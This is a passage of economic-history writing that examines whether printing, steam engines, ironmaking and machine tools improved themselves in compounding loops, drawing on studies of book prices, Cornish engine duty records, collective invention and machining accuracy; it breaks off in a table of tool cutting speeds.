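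If a 10% cut in book prices raised demand enough to make paper 4% cheaper, book prices would fall by another 2%, since paper is half the cost of a book. Each further cut would be a fifth of the one before, so the total would level off at about 12.5%. The real percentages are unknown, but the later Dutch and English prices suggest that successive cuts shrank in this way.

Larger print runs reduced the cost of typesetting per copy, even if compositors worked no faster. Buringh and van Zanden estimate that the average edition grew from about 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500, and they tentatively put it at 1,000 in 1800. If a compositor charges 100 to set a book, that adds 1 to the cost of each copy in an edition of 100, 0.2 in an edition of 500 and 0.1 in an edition of 1,000. On these figures, the typesetting cost per copy fell eight times as much in the first fifty years as in the next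 three hundred.

Competition also lowered book prices. Dittmar and Seabold find that prices in a city fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered its market, as much as in seventeen years of the adjusted downward trend. Prices fell even more when a city went from a single printer to several. Guilds did not control printing, so a newcomer could set up more easily than in many trades, although he needed a good deal of money for type and equipment.

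Rivals in distant cities did not have the same effect, because books were heavy and sensitive to damp, which made them expensive to transport. Dittmar cites contracts from the late 1500s in which carrying a book the 360 kilometres between Lyons and Poitiers added 20% to its price. Carriage and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyons to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. A printer with no competitor in his own town could therefore charge much more than his costs.

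The 25% figure means that the price record overstates how much printers improved their methods. A new rival can force a printer to accept a lower profit without either of them printing more sheets per hour, and once the excess profit is gone, further rivals can't lower prices this way. The figure doesn't directly give competition's share of the century's fall in prices, which would depend on how many firms entered how many markets. Competition may also have pushed printers to reduce their costs, but we can't separate that effect from thinner margins using prices alone.

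Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because printers may have moved to cities where the book trade was about to grow. Dittmar and Seabold therefore checked their results on what printers published by using printers' deaths, which changed the competition in a city for reasons that had little to do with what its citizens wanted to read. They found that competition also affected the content of books. Printers who could no longer compete on price alone looked for different things to print.

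### Trade secrets and Moxon's manual

Printers could publish instructions more cheaply than anyone else, but for a long time they did not publish their own. According to Dittmar, only a few men in Mainz knew how the technology worked around 1450. Typefounders kept their methods of casting movable type mostly secret for nearly a century. The earliest known published design is in *Pirotechnia* (1540), a book on metalworking by the Italian Vannoccio Biringuccio. By then, book prices in England had already stopped falling.

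Printing spread despite secrecy because workers took the knowledge with them. Van Zanden describes printers' men who moved from job to job and town to town, especially in central Europe. Anyone who wanted to learn printing in 1475 had to work beside someone who knew it, and enough such people travelled to carry the trade across most of the continent within fifty years. About a hundred towns had a press by 1480, and 236 had one by 1500.

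A full manual of the printing trade came much later. In 1683 Joseph Moxon, a London printer and globe-maker, began publishing the second volume of his *Mechanick Exercises* in instalments. It explained how to build a press, cut and cast type, set the type and print from it. Moxon wrote that type-cutters had kept their craft so secret that he could not learn of anyone who had taught it to another person.

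Book prices in England had stopped falling before Moxon published a good printing manual in 1683, and they stayed level for about another century. This suggests that a lack of printed instructions had not been holding the trade back. It is weak evidence about manuals in general, since Moxon's was a single book in English and other costs may have risen. But it fits the earlier history, because printers made their fastest progress before anyone had published a manual.

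A manual like Moxon's might do so little because it mostly describes how good printers already work. Readers could use it to bring a poor shop up to the standard of a good one, but it gave the good shop few new methods. Written instructions of this kind raise the average once. For progress to compound, someone has to keep finding and publishing improvements, and typefounders who hid their methods even from one another were not doing that.

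### The steam press of 1814

Presswork changed least of all. Dittmar describes printing technology as largely unchanged between 1500 and 1800. In England, two men at a wooden hand press were supposed to print a "token" of 250 sheets, on one side, in an hour. Around 1800 Earl Stanhope introduced an iron press that could print a larger area with each pull of the bar, but pressmen still worked it by hand.

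On 29 November 1814, *The Times* of London reported that it had printed that day's paper on a steam-driven machine at 1,100 sheets an hour, more than four times the rate of the hand press. Spread over the roughly 360 years since Gutenberg, that gain averages only 0.4% a year, but the average is misleading because most of the gain came in one step.

The machine's inventor, Friedrich Koenig, had trained as a printer in Leipzig, and he built it in London with Andreas Bauer, an engineer. Koenig knew from his training what a press had to do, but most of what made his machine fast came from outside printing. It ran on a steam engine, developed for pumping mines and driving mills, and its iron frame, gears and cylinders required accurate metalworking. A turning cylinder rolled the paper over the type, replacing the flat plate that a pressman screwed down.

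Printed knowledge may still have played a part. William Nicholson, an English chemist who edited a scientific journal, patented a cylinder press in 1790 but never built a working one, and people have long argued about how much Koenig owed to him. If Koenig learned from Nicholson's patent, a written description helped produce a better press. But he could not have used that description without the engines and machine parts that other trades supplied. Printers had done little to speed up their own presses for three and a half centuries, and the large gain came from outside their trade. In the growth equation, the feedback from printing to printing was weak, and the second loop mattered more.

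### Did printed knowledge make cities grow?

Economists have struggled to find the effect of printed knowledge on other trades in national figures. Dittmar quotes Clark's earlier verdict that printing's effect on the whole economy was "unmeasurably small" because books were a tiny part of it. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) estimate that productivity growth in England was zero until 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg. If printed knowledge was improving other trades from the start, the gains were too small or too local to raise national productivity.

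Dittmar used catalogues of early printed books to identify 205 cities that had a press by 1500, and compared their later population growth with that of cities that had none. City population is a rough but reasonable measure of prosperity for this period. More people died in towns than were born there, so a town grew only if it attracted migrants, who tended to go where there was work.

Jeremiah Dittmar's headline estimate is that cities that adopted the press early grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. In one of his main comparisons, which controls for factors such as ports, universities, rivers and political capitals, an early adopter was about 21% larger by 1600 than it would have been without a press. He calculates that printing accounted for 18% of all city growth in that century, assuming that printing cities did not grow at the expense of others.

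Dittmar gives two kinds of evidence that printers did not simply choose cities that were about to boom. First, he shows that the early adopters had grown no faster than other cities in the 1400s, after allowing for their other advantages. Second, he uses distance from Mainz. The first printers set out from there, so nearby cities tended to get a press sooner, whatever their prospects. Distance did not predict how fast a city had grown before printing, but cities that got a press early because they were near Mainz grew faster afterwards. This method fails if nearness to Mainz helped cities after 1500 in some other way, which nobody can rule out completely.

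Port cities gained the most from early printing. In other cities, the effect was modest and too small to distinguish from chance. Dittmar attributes the difference to what merchants could learn from books. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed mathematics text, was written for young men going into trade, and Luca Pacioli published the first description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Printers produced hundreds of manuals on calculating interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. Merchants in ports with long-distance trade had more use for these manuals than drapers in inland towns.

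Dittmar thinks print probably did less for industry, where new techniques depended on skilled workers moving from place to place. His results suggest that cheap books made merchants better at business and that the cities where those merchants lived grew larger. They therefore don't support the broader claim that printed technical knowledge improved everything else.

The results also look more like a single rise than like compounding. The early adopters' lead was about 21% in 1600, 30% in 1700 and 35% in 1800, so most of it came in the first century. After 1600, the difference in growth rates was not statistically significant in Dittmar's full sample. This doesn't show that printing had stopped helping, because presses were spreading to other cities. If printing helped later adopters as much as early ones, the lead would stop widening even though both groups were growing faster than they would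 have without it.

### Books and later growth

Baten and van Zanden made a wider comparison, across whole countries, in *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth*. They used editions published per head as a measure of advanced reading skills, and tested whether a country's book production in the first half of each century predicted real wage growth into the second half. After allowing for starting wages, farmland, overseas trade and limits on a ruler's power to seize property, they found that a country one standard deviation higher in books per head had wage growth more than half a standard deviation higher.

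Richer people buy more books, so prosperity could have increased book production rather than the other way around. Measuring book production before the wage growth reduces this problem, but a country that was already growing richer might have had both more books and faster wage growth. Baten and van Zanden therefore also predicted book production from literacy and from book production nearly a century earlier, and used the predicted values in place of the actual ones. This only partly solves the problem, because the literacy figures are mostly straight lines drawn between estimates for 1500 and 1800, and literate workers may well earn more for reasons unrelated to books.

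The result calls for caution because real wages fell in most of these countries over the period, as populations grew faster than the food supply. Only Britain and the Netherlands had returned to their late medieval wage level by the early eighteenth century. So for most of the period, more books were associated with a smaller fall in wages rather than a rise.

Baten and van Zanden then tested the idea on later growth in a larger group of countries. Between 1750 and 1800, printers in the Netherlands published 538 editions a year per million people, those in Sweden 219, those in Britain 198 and those in the United States 141. The figure was almost 7 in Japan, about 3 in China and close to zero in India and Indonesia. Countries with more books generally had faster growth in income per head between 1820 and 1913. But countries like Sweden and colonial Indonesia differed in many other ways that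 could also explain this pattern. Within Europe, the Dutch printed well over twice as many editions per head as the British, but Britain industrialised first.

Counting all books together also doesn't show what people were reading. *Technology of Cultural Transmission I* (Hugh-Jones and Tvede, 2022) objects that much early printing was religious. It cites counts that put religious works at 45% of the earliest Italian printed books, about 40% of English editions from 1480 to 1640 and 35% of all European editions from 1454 to 1600. Their share of copies was probably higher, because religious books tended to have larger print runs. Most craft knowledge was never in books, because apprentices learned it by working with a master and guilds guarded it.

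Their own explanation is that religious books taught people habits that were useful in a commercial economy, such as saving, hard work and honesty with business partners. They also argue that new ideas and cheap ways to spread them make each other more valuable. A press is less useful to engineers when there is little technical knowledge to print, and an engineer has less reason to write down a discovery when few people can afford the book. On this view, the second loop would start slowly and strengthen as technical knowledge built up.

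Queiró's study can test some of this, because he separated books by subject. He collected library records for 5.5 million books published in ten western European countries between 1450 and 1800, and matched them to the cities where they were published. He then tested whether a city's population grew faster after its printers had published more. Comparing each city with itself over time avoids the problem that places such as London and a small Spanish town differ in many ways. He also allowed for events that affected a whole country at once.

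He found that book production was a strong predictor of later growth. Books on technology and finance had the strongest links with growth, and books on medicine and history also had reliable links. Science books as a whole had no reliable link, but those on chemistry and geology did, which makes sense in an age of new chemical industries and coal mining. Religious and literary books, which together made up most of the total, had no reliable link either. This counts against the idea that people learned profitable habits from devotional reading, at least if they read the books in the city where they were printed.

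Queiró's study is the best evidence that the content of books mattered, but it has weaknesses. Only 12% of the records give a subject, and the share is higher for England than for France or Germany, so he had to scale up the counts for each country and year. When he analysed countries separately, the overall result held in all of them except England, perhaps because London printed much of what the rest of England read. A city whose workshops and banks were expanding might also have ordered books on technology and finance before its population grew.

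The timing gives some support to the idea of a slow-starting loop. Queiró finds that books on technology took off only in the eighteenth century, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth in England rose from 3% a decade in 1600–1760 to 6% a decade in 1770–1860. But coal mining, overseas trade and much else also grew in this era, and may also explain the faster growth. Even 6% a decade is only 0.6% a year, about a third of the rate at which books became cheaper in the first century of printing.

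Printing may also have encouraged people to produce more knowledge. Dittmar and Seabold found that the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing, and that professors' pay rose sharply after presses spread through Italy in the 1470s. Pay rose most for those who taught scientific subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, and universities began to offer more courses in them. A scholar could now build a reputation among readers he had never met. That changed how people found improvements, as the smith's notes did, although discoveries in anatomy were of little use to millwrights. Mechanics still learned mostly from one another, and Cornwall's steam engineers had no regular printed reports of how each other's engines performed until 1811.

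## Iron and steam: engines, furnaces and shared designs

Koenig's press needed a steam engine and accurate ironwork, and the trades that supplied these also depended on each other. Founders cast engine cylinders from iron. Engines pumped water out of coal mines and blew air into furnaces, where ironmasters used coke, made by baking coal, to turn ore into iron. A better engine could therefore make iron cheaper, which could in turn make engines cheaper.

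These links formed over most of a century. In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke instead of charcoal at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam pump for mines. By the 1720s the Coalbrookdale works was casting iron cylinders for Newcomen engines. In the 1740s its owners installed an engine to pump water back up to the waterwheels that drove the furnace bellows, so the furnaces no longer had to stop in dry summers.

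John Wilkinson, another ironmaster, bored the accurate cylinders that a better steam engine needed, then used that engine to make iron. James Watt had designed an engine that burned much less coal than Newcomen's, because it condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Newcomen's builders had sealed the gaps around the piston with a layer of water, but that would have cooled Watt's cylinder, so Watt needed one bored accurately enough for the piston to fit closely. Existing boring machines held the cutter at the end of a long bar, which sagged and followed the faults in the casting. In about 1775 Wilkinson ran a stiff bar through the cylinder, supported it at both ends and moved the cutter along it. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was nowhere out by more than the thickness of an old shilling. In 1776 one of the first Watt engines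 began blowing air into Wilkinson's furnace.

### How much of a gain came back

Multiplying cost shares around the loop gives a rough idea of its strength. The shares here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that iron makes up 20% of the cost of owning and running an engine, blowing engines 5% of the cost of iron, pumping engines 10% of the cost of coal, and coal 40% of the cost of iron. The route through the furnace blast then has a strength of 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, and the route through the mines 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.008. Together, the two routes turn any saving in the cost of iron into a further saving less than 2% as large. Doubling all four shares raises that only to about 10%, so the loop would multiply an outside gain by about 1.1 at most.

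A later estimate suggests that the 5% share is not too low. In *Hard Driving and Efficiency*, Berck (1977) put the capital cost of a modern American ironworks in the late 1880s at about 31 cents per ton of iron, or about 2% of the $14 to $17 it cost to make a ton. That figure includes the furnaces and their linings as well as the blowing engines, but not the engines' fuel and attendants.

Cost shares show how a small cut in the price of an input affects the price of what is made with it, but they don't measure what engines made possible. Engines let miners work seams that would otherwise have flooded, and let ironmasters build furnaces away from fast streams. These gains were large, but a furnace owner could replace his water wheel with an engine only once. Further gains had to come from better engines and furnaces.

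Coal-mine owners had little reason to improve the engines. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, explains that the Newcomen engine's heavy fuel use hardly mattered at a coal mine, where coal was cheap. Fuel use mattered a great deal at the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal came by sea from Wales. The best-documented gains in engine efficiency therefore came from mines that produced neither coal nor iron.

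### Seventy years of engine records

Engineers judged a pumping engine by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The table gives the duty figures that Nuvolari collected and converts them, assuming good coal, into the share of the coal's energy that went into lifting water.

| Engine | Duty, in millions | Share of the coal's energy |
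|---|---|---|
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 1.1% |
| Watt's early engines | 18 | 2.1% |
| Watt's engine, fully developed | 26 | 3.1% |
| Best Cornish engines, 1821 | 47 | 5.6% |
| Best Cornish engines, 1844 | over 100 | 12% |

The duty of the best engines rose in bursts from 1772 to 1844, though its average growth of 3.3% a year would count as compounding progress. Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, found from records of fuel consumption that engineers' skill had improved unevenly even before Watt.

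Watt's separate condenser gave the first large gain. After his patent expired in 1800, Cornish mine owners neglected their engines for about eleven years, content to have stopped paying royalties. Then came a second period of rapid growth. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, dates it from about 1811 to 1846, followed by diminishing returns. So the percentage rate of improvement rose after a pause, stayed high for a generation and then fell.

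Most of the second burst came from using steam at higher pressure and letting it expand. In a Watt engine, steam at little more than atmospheric pressure pushed the piston for most of its stroke. Cornish engineers admitted steam at higher pressure, closed the valve early and let the trapped steam expand to push the piston the rest of the way. This got more work from each pound of steam, and they could get more still by raising the pressure and closing the valve sooner. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, also listed larger boilers, better pump work and great care in preventing heat loss among the improvements. He found it hard to say when, how or by whom each one had been made.

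This method had a limit. An engine that takes in steam at 140°C, roughly what a Cornish boiler supplied, and condenses it at 40°C can turn at most about a quarter of the steam's heat into work, and some of the coal's heat never reaches the steam. The best engines of 1844 were already about halfway to that limit. Higher pressure would have raised the limit, but the engines ran day and night, and pressure strained their valves, beams and pumps. Most improvements came into use when mines installed new engines, and mines had less reason to do so as Cornish copper mining declined after the mid-1850s.

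### Did Watt's patent delay progress?

Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, and from 1777 to 1801 Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall. They charged each mine a third of what their engine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. If the old engine would have burned £1,000 of coal a year and the new one burned £400, the mine paid them £200. Mine owners welcomed these terms at first but came to resent them, partly because payments were highest in winter, when the mines had the most water to pump and produced the least ore.

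Nuvolari argues in *Collective Inventions* that Watt's patent seriously harmed innovation. Watt claimed six features, including the closed cylinder top and the use of steam pressure to push the piston, and nobody could move far from Newcomen's design without using one of them. Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer, patented an engine in 1781 in which steam expanded through two cylinders in turn. He later found that it worked much better with a separate condenser, which Watt's patent covered. Parliament refused to extend Hornblower's patent, and in 1799 the courts upheld Watt's against other engine builders.

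But Hornblower's engine, even with a condenser, only matched a good Watt engine, because two cylinders gave little advantage at low pressure. The patent therefore held him back only if he would otherwise have used high pressure. His discussion of high pressure with the Cornish scientist Davies Gilbert in about 1785 suggests that he might have.

Both defenders and critics of patents can use the duty figures. The best engine's duty rose from 9.45 million in 1772 to 26 million by 1800 at the latest, or at least 3.7% a year, slightly faster than in the following 44 years. Defenders can credit that gain to the protection that made it worthwhile for Boulton to finance Watt. Critics can argue that growth should be measured from the 18 million of Watt's early engines, because he had already invented the condenser when he applied for the patent. Measured that way, duty grew only 1.6% a year from 1777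 to 1800, about half the rate from 1821 to 1844.

The evidence from after 1800 is also mixed. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, took out a joint patent on a high-pressure engine in 1802, and *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* describes engine building as far more competitive once Watt's patent had expired. Both facts suggest that Watt's patent had been holding people back. But Cornish pumping engines did not improve for another decade. The patent probably delayed work on high-pressure steam by some years, but its expiry alone did not make the mines more efficient.

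### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers began publishing a monthly table of each engine's design, operation and duty. They wanted to identify the best methods quickly and make the engineers compete. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, to compile the table, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* and continued until 1904.

The tables were useful because nobody could calculate in advance how a new engine would perform. Boilers, steam pressure, valves and pumps all affected one another, and physicists had no correct theory of heat engines. Engineers could instead compare dozens of working examples. In 1839 Lean's sons grouped the reported engines by size and found that duty rose with cylinder diameter up to 80 inches, then fell. Twenty years later the engineer James Sims recommended 85 inches as the best size, and advised mines that needed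 more power to build two engines. The *Reporter* left out important details such as boiler pressure, but engineers learned these through letters and visits. Like the smith's notes, this kind of record could have helped users of any complicated machine.

Cornish engineers also mostly stopped patenting. Cornwall accounted for 9.4% of British steam-engine patents up to 1812 and 0.9% from 1813 to 1852, when its engineers were building the most efficient engines in the country. Trevithick did not patent the high-pressure pumping engine he built at the Wheal Prosper mine in 1812, and it became the model for most later ones. This attitude could also hold back a good engine. In 1841 Sims patented a two-cylinder engine that soon had the second-best duty in the *Reporter*, but mine owners and other engineers avoided it because of the patent.

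### Taller furnaces in Cleveland

The economic historian Robert Allen had found the same behaviour in the iron industry. In *Collective Invention* (1983), which gave the practice its name, he studied the Cleveland district of north-east England between 1850 and 1875. A firm that built a blast furnace to a new design told its competitors how the furnace was built and how well it worked. If the furnace had lower costs, the next firm to build one took the change further and published its own results. Ironmasters presented papers to engineering societies, printed designs in technical journals, and let rivals walk around their works.

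Over those 25 years they raised the height of furnaces from 50 to 80 feet and the temperature of the air blast from 600 to 1,400°F. In a taller furnace the hot gases spent longer warming the ore as they rose, so less heat escaped at the top. Hotter air supplied heat that would otherwise have had to come from coke. Nuvolari calls the fuel saving dramatic but gives no figure, and the furnaces' dimensions alone don't show whether the percentage gains shrank over time. The district's output rose from 275,000 tons in 1854 to two million in 1873, about 11% a year, but that growth reflects new investment and demand as well as better furnaces.

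Cleveland firms made progress by trial and error because they changed a design a little at a time and learned from furnaces that other firms had paid for. But a later US Bureau of Mines report, *Progress in Blast-Furnace Research*, counted at least twenty interacting factors in a furnace's design and operation, and called trial and error useless because there were too many combinations to test. Small changes can lead to a good design near the existing one, but they may miss a better one that requires changing many things together.

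### Why rivals told each other

A firm that gives away an improvement would normally expect its rivals to cut their prices. This risk was small in Cornwall because investors usually held shares in several mines and gained when any of those mines saved coal. Mines hired independent engineers for one job at a time, and a high figure in the *Reporter* was good advertising for them. Cleveland firms also used outside engineers, and cheaper smelting raised the value of the district's iron ore.

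Bessen and Nuvolari (2017) give a more general reason in *Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents*. Rivals lose little by sharing a new technology as long as an older one still supplies much of the market. Suppose that producers using the old method spend 100 to make a unit, and that cost sets the price. Two firms with a new method can each make it for 60, but neither can expand quickly, perhaps because few people know how to run the machinery. If one firm finds a way to cut its cost to 50, it earns 50 on each unit whether or not it tells the other, so it loses nothing by sharing and may learn something useful in return.

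Once the new method takes over the market, competition lowers the price to about 60. A firm that can produce for 50 then earns about 10 a unit if it keeps its method secret, and nothing if all its rivals learn the method. Bessen and Nuvolari therefore expect sharing to stop when the old technology disappears.

Their history of American power looms fits this prediction. Mechanics shared designs freely while machine-made cloth competed with handwoven cloth and British imports. By 1833 machine-made cloth had replaced both in the market for coarse cloth, and loom patents then rose sharply. In Cornwall, competition between mines stayed restricted for longer, because only a limited number of places had ore worth mining. The mines sold copper on a world market, so one mine's lower coal bill did little to reduce its neighbour's selling price.

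Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, considers collective invention marginal. He counted three well-documented cases, which he thought needed unusual circumstances and did not last long. Nuvolari replies with other possible cases, including Dutch millwrights, Lyon silk makers and the builders of steamboats on American rivers. Of more than 600 American steam-engine patents up to 1847, only about forty went to people in the western river towns, although productivity was growing faster in steamboats there than in any other major form of transport.

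### Did sharing cause the gains?

Nuvolari attributes the steady improvement in Cornish engines to the publication of the Lean reports. The timing fits, but Trevithick and fellow Cornish engineer Arthur Woolf introduced high-pressure engines to the mines at almost the same time. High pressure would have raised duty even without the reports. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, starts with the period's many inventions to explain the gains and uses the Lean reports to measure them.

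Other changes also raised duty. Some of the early rise must have come from maintaining engines that their owners had neglected. As mines got deeper they needed bigger engines, and duty rose with size up to a point. Local foundries learned to make parts that Cornwall had bought from elsewhere. The reported figures may be too high for some engines, because an engineer's reputation depended on them. In 1847 William West withdrew his engines from the *Reporter*, complaining that it understated their duty, and had them listed in a rival publication.

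Bessen and Nuvolari's explanation makes the effect of sharing harder to measure. If firms share mainly when a technology is new, they share while the easiest improvements are still available. Progress would then be fast during periods of sharing and slow afterwards, even if sharing made no difference. The known cases are also nearly all successes, because historians would be less likely to study a district whose firms shared results but learned little.

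A fair comparison would need a similar district where firms kept secrets. Speaking from experience, the French ironmaster Eugène Schneider told a British parliamentary committee in 1871 that secretive districts seldom advanced quickly, while Cleveland, where everybody told their neighbours what worked, had become the world's leading iron district in fifteen years. He gave no measurements, and Cleveland's abundant ore could also explain some of its growth.

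Lancashire's engineers could read the Cornish results, and Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, report that people widely discussed the new engine's efficiency from the start. Yet Lancashire mills kept using Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s. Coal was cheaper there, so they had less to gain from a more efficient engine. Some engineers also refused to believe the figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted but mistaken theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, less than the best Cornish engines had achieved in 1821.

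Sharing probably sped up the Cornish gains. The cylinder tables show one way it helped, since no single mine owned enough engines to find the best size. But coal was also expensive, a promising new method was available, and engineers were competing for work, so it is impossible to tell from these records how much of the 3.3% annual gain would have remained without sharing.

### Hard driving: an open debate with slow results

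In the 1880s American ironmasters began *hard driving*, forcing air into iron furnaces at about 9 pounds per square inch instead of the 5 usual in Britain. The extra air burned more coke each hour, and Berck estimates that a furnace of the same size produced 50% more iron. The method needed more powerful blowing engines, so this gain in iron output depended directly on steam power.

British ironmasters were well aware of hard driving and argued about it with Americans in the journal of the Iron and Steel Institute. Lowthian Bell, one of their leaders, visited American works in 1874 and 1890, and objected that hard driving wore out furnace linings and used too much coke. An engineer from Chicago replied that his furnaces did wear out quickly, but he calculated that the extra iron more than paid for the new linings. Berck assumes that a lining lasted 2.5 years in a hard-driven furnace and 12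 years in a British one.

Berck tested the argument with data on 97 furnaces in 1889 and found that harder driving saved fuel and labour. It probably saved capital too, if the extra output was as large as its supporters claimed. He estimated that Britain's slower method cost its ironmasters about 5% of the price of iron in total. Deirdre McCloskey had concluded from national averages that Britain was more efficient. Berck objected that high American prices had kept old, wasteful furnaces in business, which lowered the American average. His own comparison is not conclusive either, because only seven of the 97 furnaces were English.

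If he is right, British firms neglected a published improvement for years, but the improvement was fairly small. They also had less reason than American firms to adopt it. American iron output rose more than fivefold between 1870 and 1890, while British output rose by about a third. American owners could sell the extra iron at a high profit and were often building new furnaces anyway, whereas British owners had to rebuild old ones to save a few per cent.

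Rivalry mattered in America too. Two Pittsburgh furnaces, the Lucy and the Isabella, competed for the record for weekly output, which rose from about 500 tons in 1872 to about 1,000 in 1881, or 8% a year. Better methods were only part of the reason for American progress. Allen (1977), in *The Peculiar Productivity History of American Blast Furnaces, 1840–1913*, found little growth in productivity before 1870 and rapid growth from then until 1890, and he traced much of the American experience to changes in the ores that furnaces could obtain.

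### Steel and the limit on fuel

American steelmakers seem to have improved even faster. Henry Bessemer's process made steel by blowing air through molten pig iron, the crude metal from a blast furnace. The American firms that licensed it in the 1860s had to open their plants to one another, and their engineers met often to discuss problems. Bessen and Nuvolari report that the price of a ton of steel rails, minus the cost of the pig iron, fell from $122 in 1867 to $27 in 1877. That is a fall of 78%, or an average of 14% a year.

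This figure probably overstates the gain in productivity. At first the American mills priced their rails just below British ones, which carried a heavy import tariff, so the $122 included a large profit margin. By 1877 the Americans supplied over half the market and had much less room to overcharge. That year the firms also closed their patent pool to newcomers, as the theory of sharing predicts. Progress continued afterwards, but Bessen and Nuvolari place most of the gain in the first decade.

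At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, output per worker rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years with no major investment, a total gain of about a third. The Swedish economist Erik Lundberg described the case in 1961, and economists have since called such gains the *Horndal effect*. They usually attribute them to learning through practice. Horndal comes closer than most examples to compounding without growing inputs, but it is a single works over a short period, and its gains did not depend on using its own steel to make better machines.

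Chemistry limits how far ironmaking can reduce its fuel use. Separating a tonne of iron from the oxygen in rich ore takes about 7.4 gigajoules of energy, and heating and melting it takes roughly another 1.3. Burning about 0.3 tonnes of coke releases that much heat. American furnaces used about 1.2 tonnes of coke per tonne of iron in 1889, according to figures Berck quotes, and good modern furnaces use about half a tonne of coke and coal combined. Fuel use has therefore fallen by an average of only about 0.7% a year, and even a perfect furnace could save no more than another 40%. A real blast furnace cannot save that much, because some carbon has to leave it as partly burned gas for the ore to turn into iron.

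## Metal tools that make better metal tools

Steam engines supplied only a small part of what ironmasters needed. Machine tools, the power-driven machines that cut and shape metal, depend much more on each other. Machinists turn the spindles of new lathes on old lathes, and cut the gears of new milling machines on old gear-cutters. They are doing on an industrial scale what a blacksmith does when he forges a hammer with a hammer, so machine tools should be a good place to look for compounding progress. A better machine tool may be more accurate or faster, and the two kinds of improvement have different histories.

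### Accuracy from inaccurate tools

A machine tool tends to pass on its faults to the parts it makes. If the guides that carry a lathe's cutting edge are bent, the shafts it cuts will vary in thickness, and looseness and wear add further errors. If toolmakers had only copied existing lathes, each generation would have been slightly worse than the last, so they needed methods that cancelled errors.

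With one such method, a mechanic can make three flat metal plates without having a flat one to start from. He smears pigment on one plate and rubs another against it. The pigment marks the high spots, which he scrapes down until the plates touch all over. Two plates aren't enough, because a slightly domed plate fits a slightly hollow one perfectly, so he fits each of the three to both of the others. Suppose the middles of the plates bulge by *a*, *b* and *c*, counting a hollow as negative. If every pair fits, then:

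*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0

The first two equations make *a* equal to *c*, and the third then makes both of them zero, so all three plates are flat. (The mechanic also turns the plates between fittings, because some twisted surfaces fit each other in only one position.)

Joseph Whitworth, an English toolmaker, described this method publicly in 1840. The plates become flat because the maker compares them with one another, so a better scraper would save time without making them much flatter. But a flat plate helps in making other tools, because a builder can test a lathe's guides against it and correct them.

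Screws needed a different method. In the lathes that Henry Maudslay built in London around 1800, a long screw moved the cutting edge along the work, so any fault in that screw reappeared in every screw the lathe cut. Maudslay could reduce the effect of uneven thread spacing with a long nut. One of his screws had 50 threads to the inch and a nut a foot long, which gripped 600 threads at once. Some threads were slightly ahead of their proper place and others slightly behind, so the nut moved more evenly than any one thread would have allowed. If the errors were independent, averaging 600 of them would make the nut's error about 24 times smaller than a single thread's. Averaging would not correct a screw whose threads were all slightly too far apart, and the maker had to detect that fault by measuring.

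Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, built a measuring machine that used a screw with 20 threads to the inch. He turned the screw through a 200-toothed wheel driven by a dial with 250 divisions. Since 20 × 200 × 250 is a million, turning the dial by one division moved the screw by a millionth of an inch. The machine could show very small differences between two gauges, although its readings were only as accurate as its screw.

 

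The best-known long record of machining accuracy is a chart that the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi published in 1983. It has separate lines for normal, precision and ultra-precision machining, according to the trade magazine Production Machining (2009). The line for normal machining runs from errors of roughly 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) in the early twentieth century to about 0.2 micrometres in 2020, a 500-fold improvement at a fairly steady 5 to 6% a year.

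Progress looks steady partly because Taniguchi drew smooth lines through scattered examples, and everything after 1983 was a forecast. The finest work also came to depend on other processes, such as removing material with beams of ions. Earlier figures don't fit on one line. Wilkinson's cylinder of the 1770s was out by roughly a millimetre, but it was 50 inches across. In the 1850s Whitworth said his men could easily work to a ten-thousandth of an inch, or 2.5 micrometres, which is far better than Taniguchi's figure for ordinary work half a century later. Accuracy probably did compound in the twentieth century, but the chart doesn't show how many more engineers it took.

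### Faster cutting

Steel can cut steel because its hardness depends on how it was heated and cooled. A toolmaker cools a piece slowly to leave it soft, cuts it to shape with a hardened tool, then hardens it by heating and quenching. Heat is the main limit on cutting speed, because a fast cut makes the tool's edge hot enough to soften. Older tool steels stayed hard only up to about 350°F, according to a figure quoted in *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969).

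In the late 1890s Frederick Taylor, an engineer, and Maunsel White, a metallurgist, tested tool steels at the Bethlehem Steel works in Pennsylvania. They found that certain alloys containing tungsten and chromium made much better tools when heated almost to melting point and then cooled. This *high-speed steel* stayed hard up to about 1,100°F. At the Paris Exposition of 1900 it made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Taylor later counted between 30,000 and 50,000 cutting experiments in the 26 years of research behind the discovery.

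The speeds in the table come from *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry* (Duke and Brand, 1981). The times are for an imaginary part that took 100 minutes to cut before 1900, assuming that only the speed changed.

| Cutting edge | Speed, feet per minute | Cutting time, minutes | With 50 minutes of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel, until 1900 | 25 | 100 | 150 |
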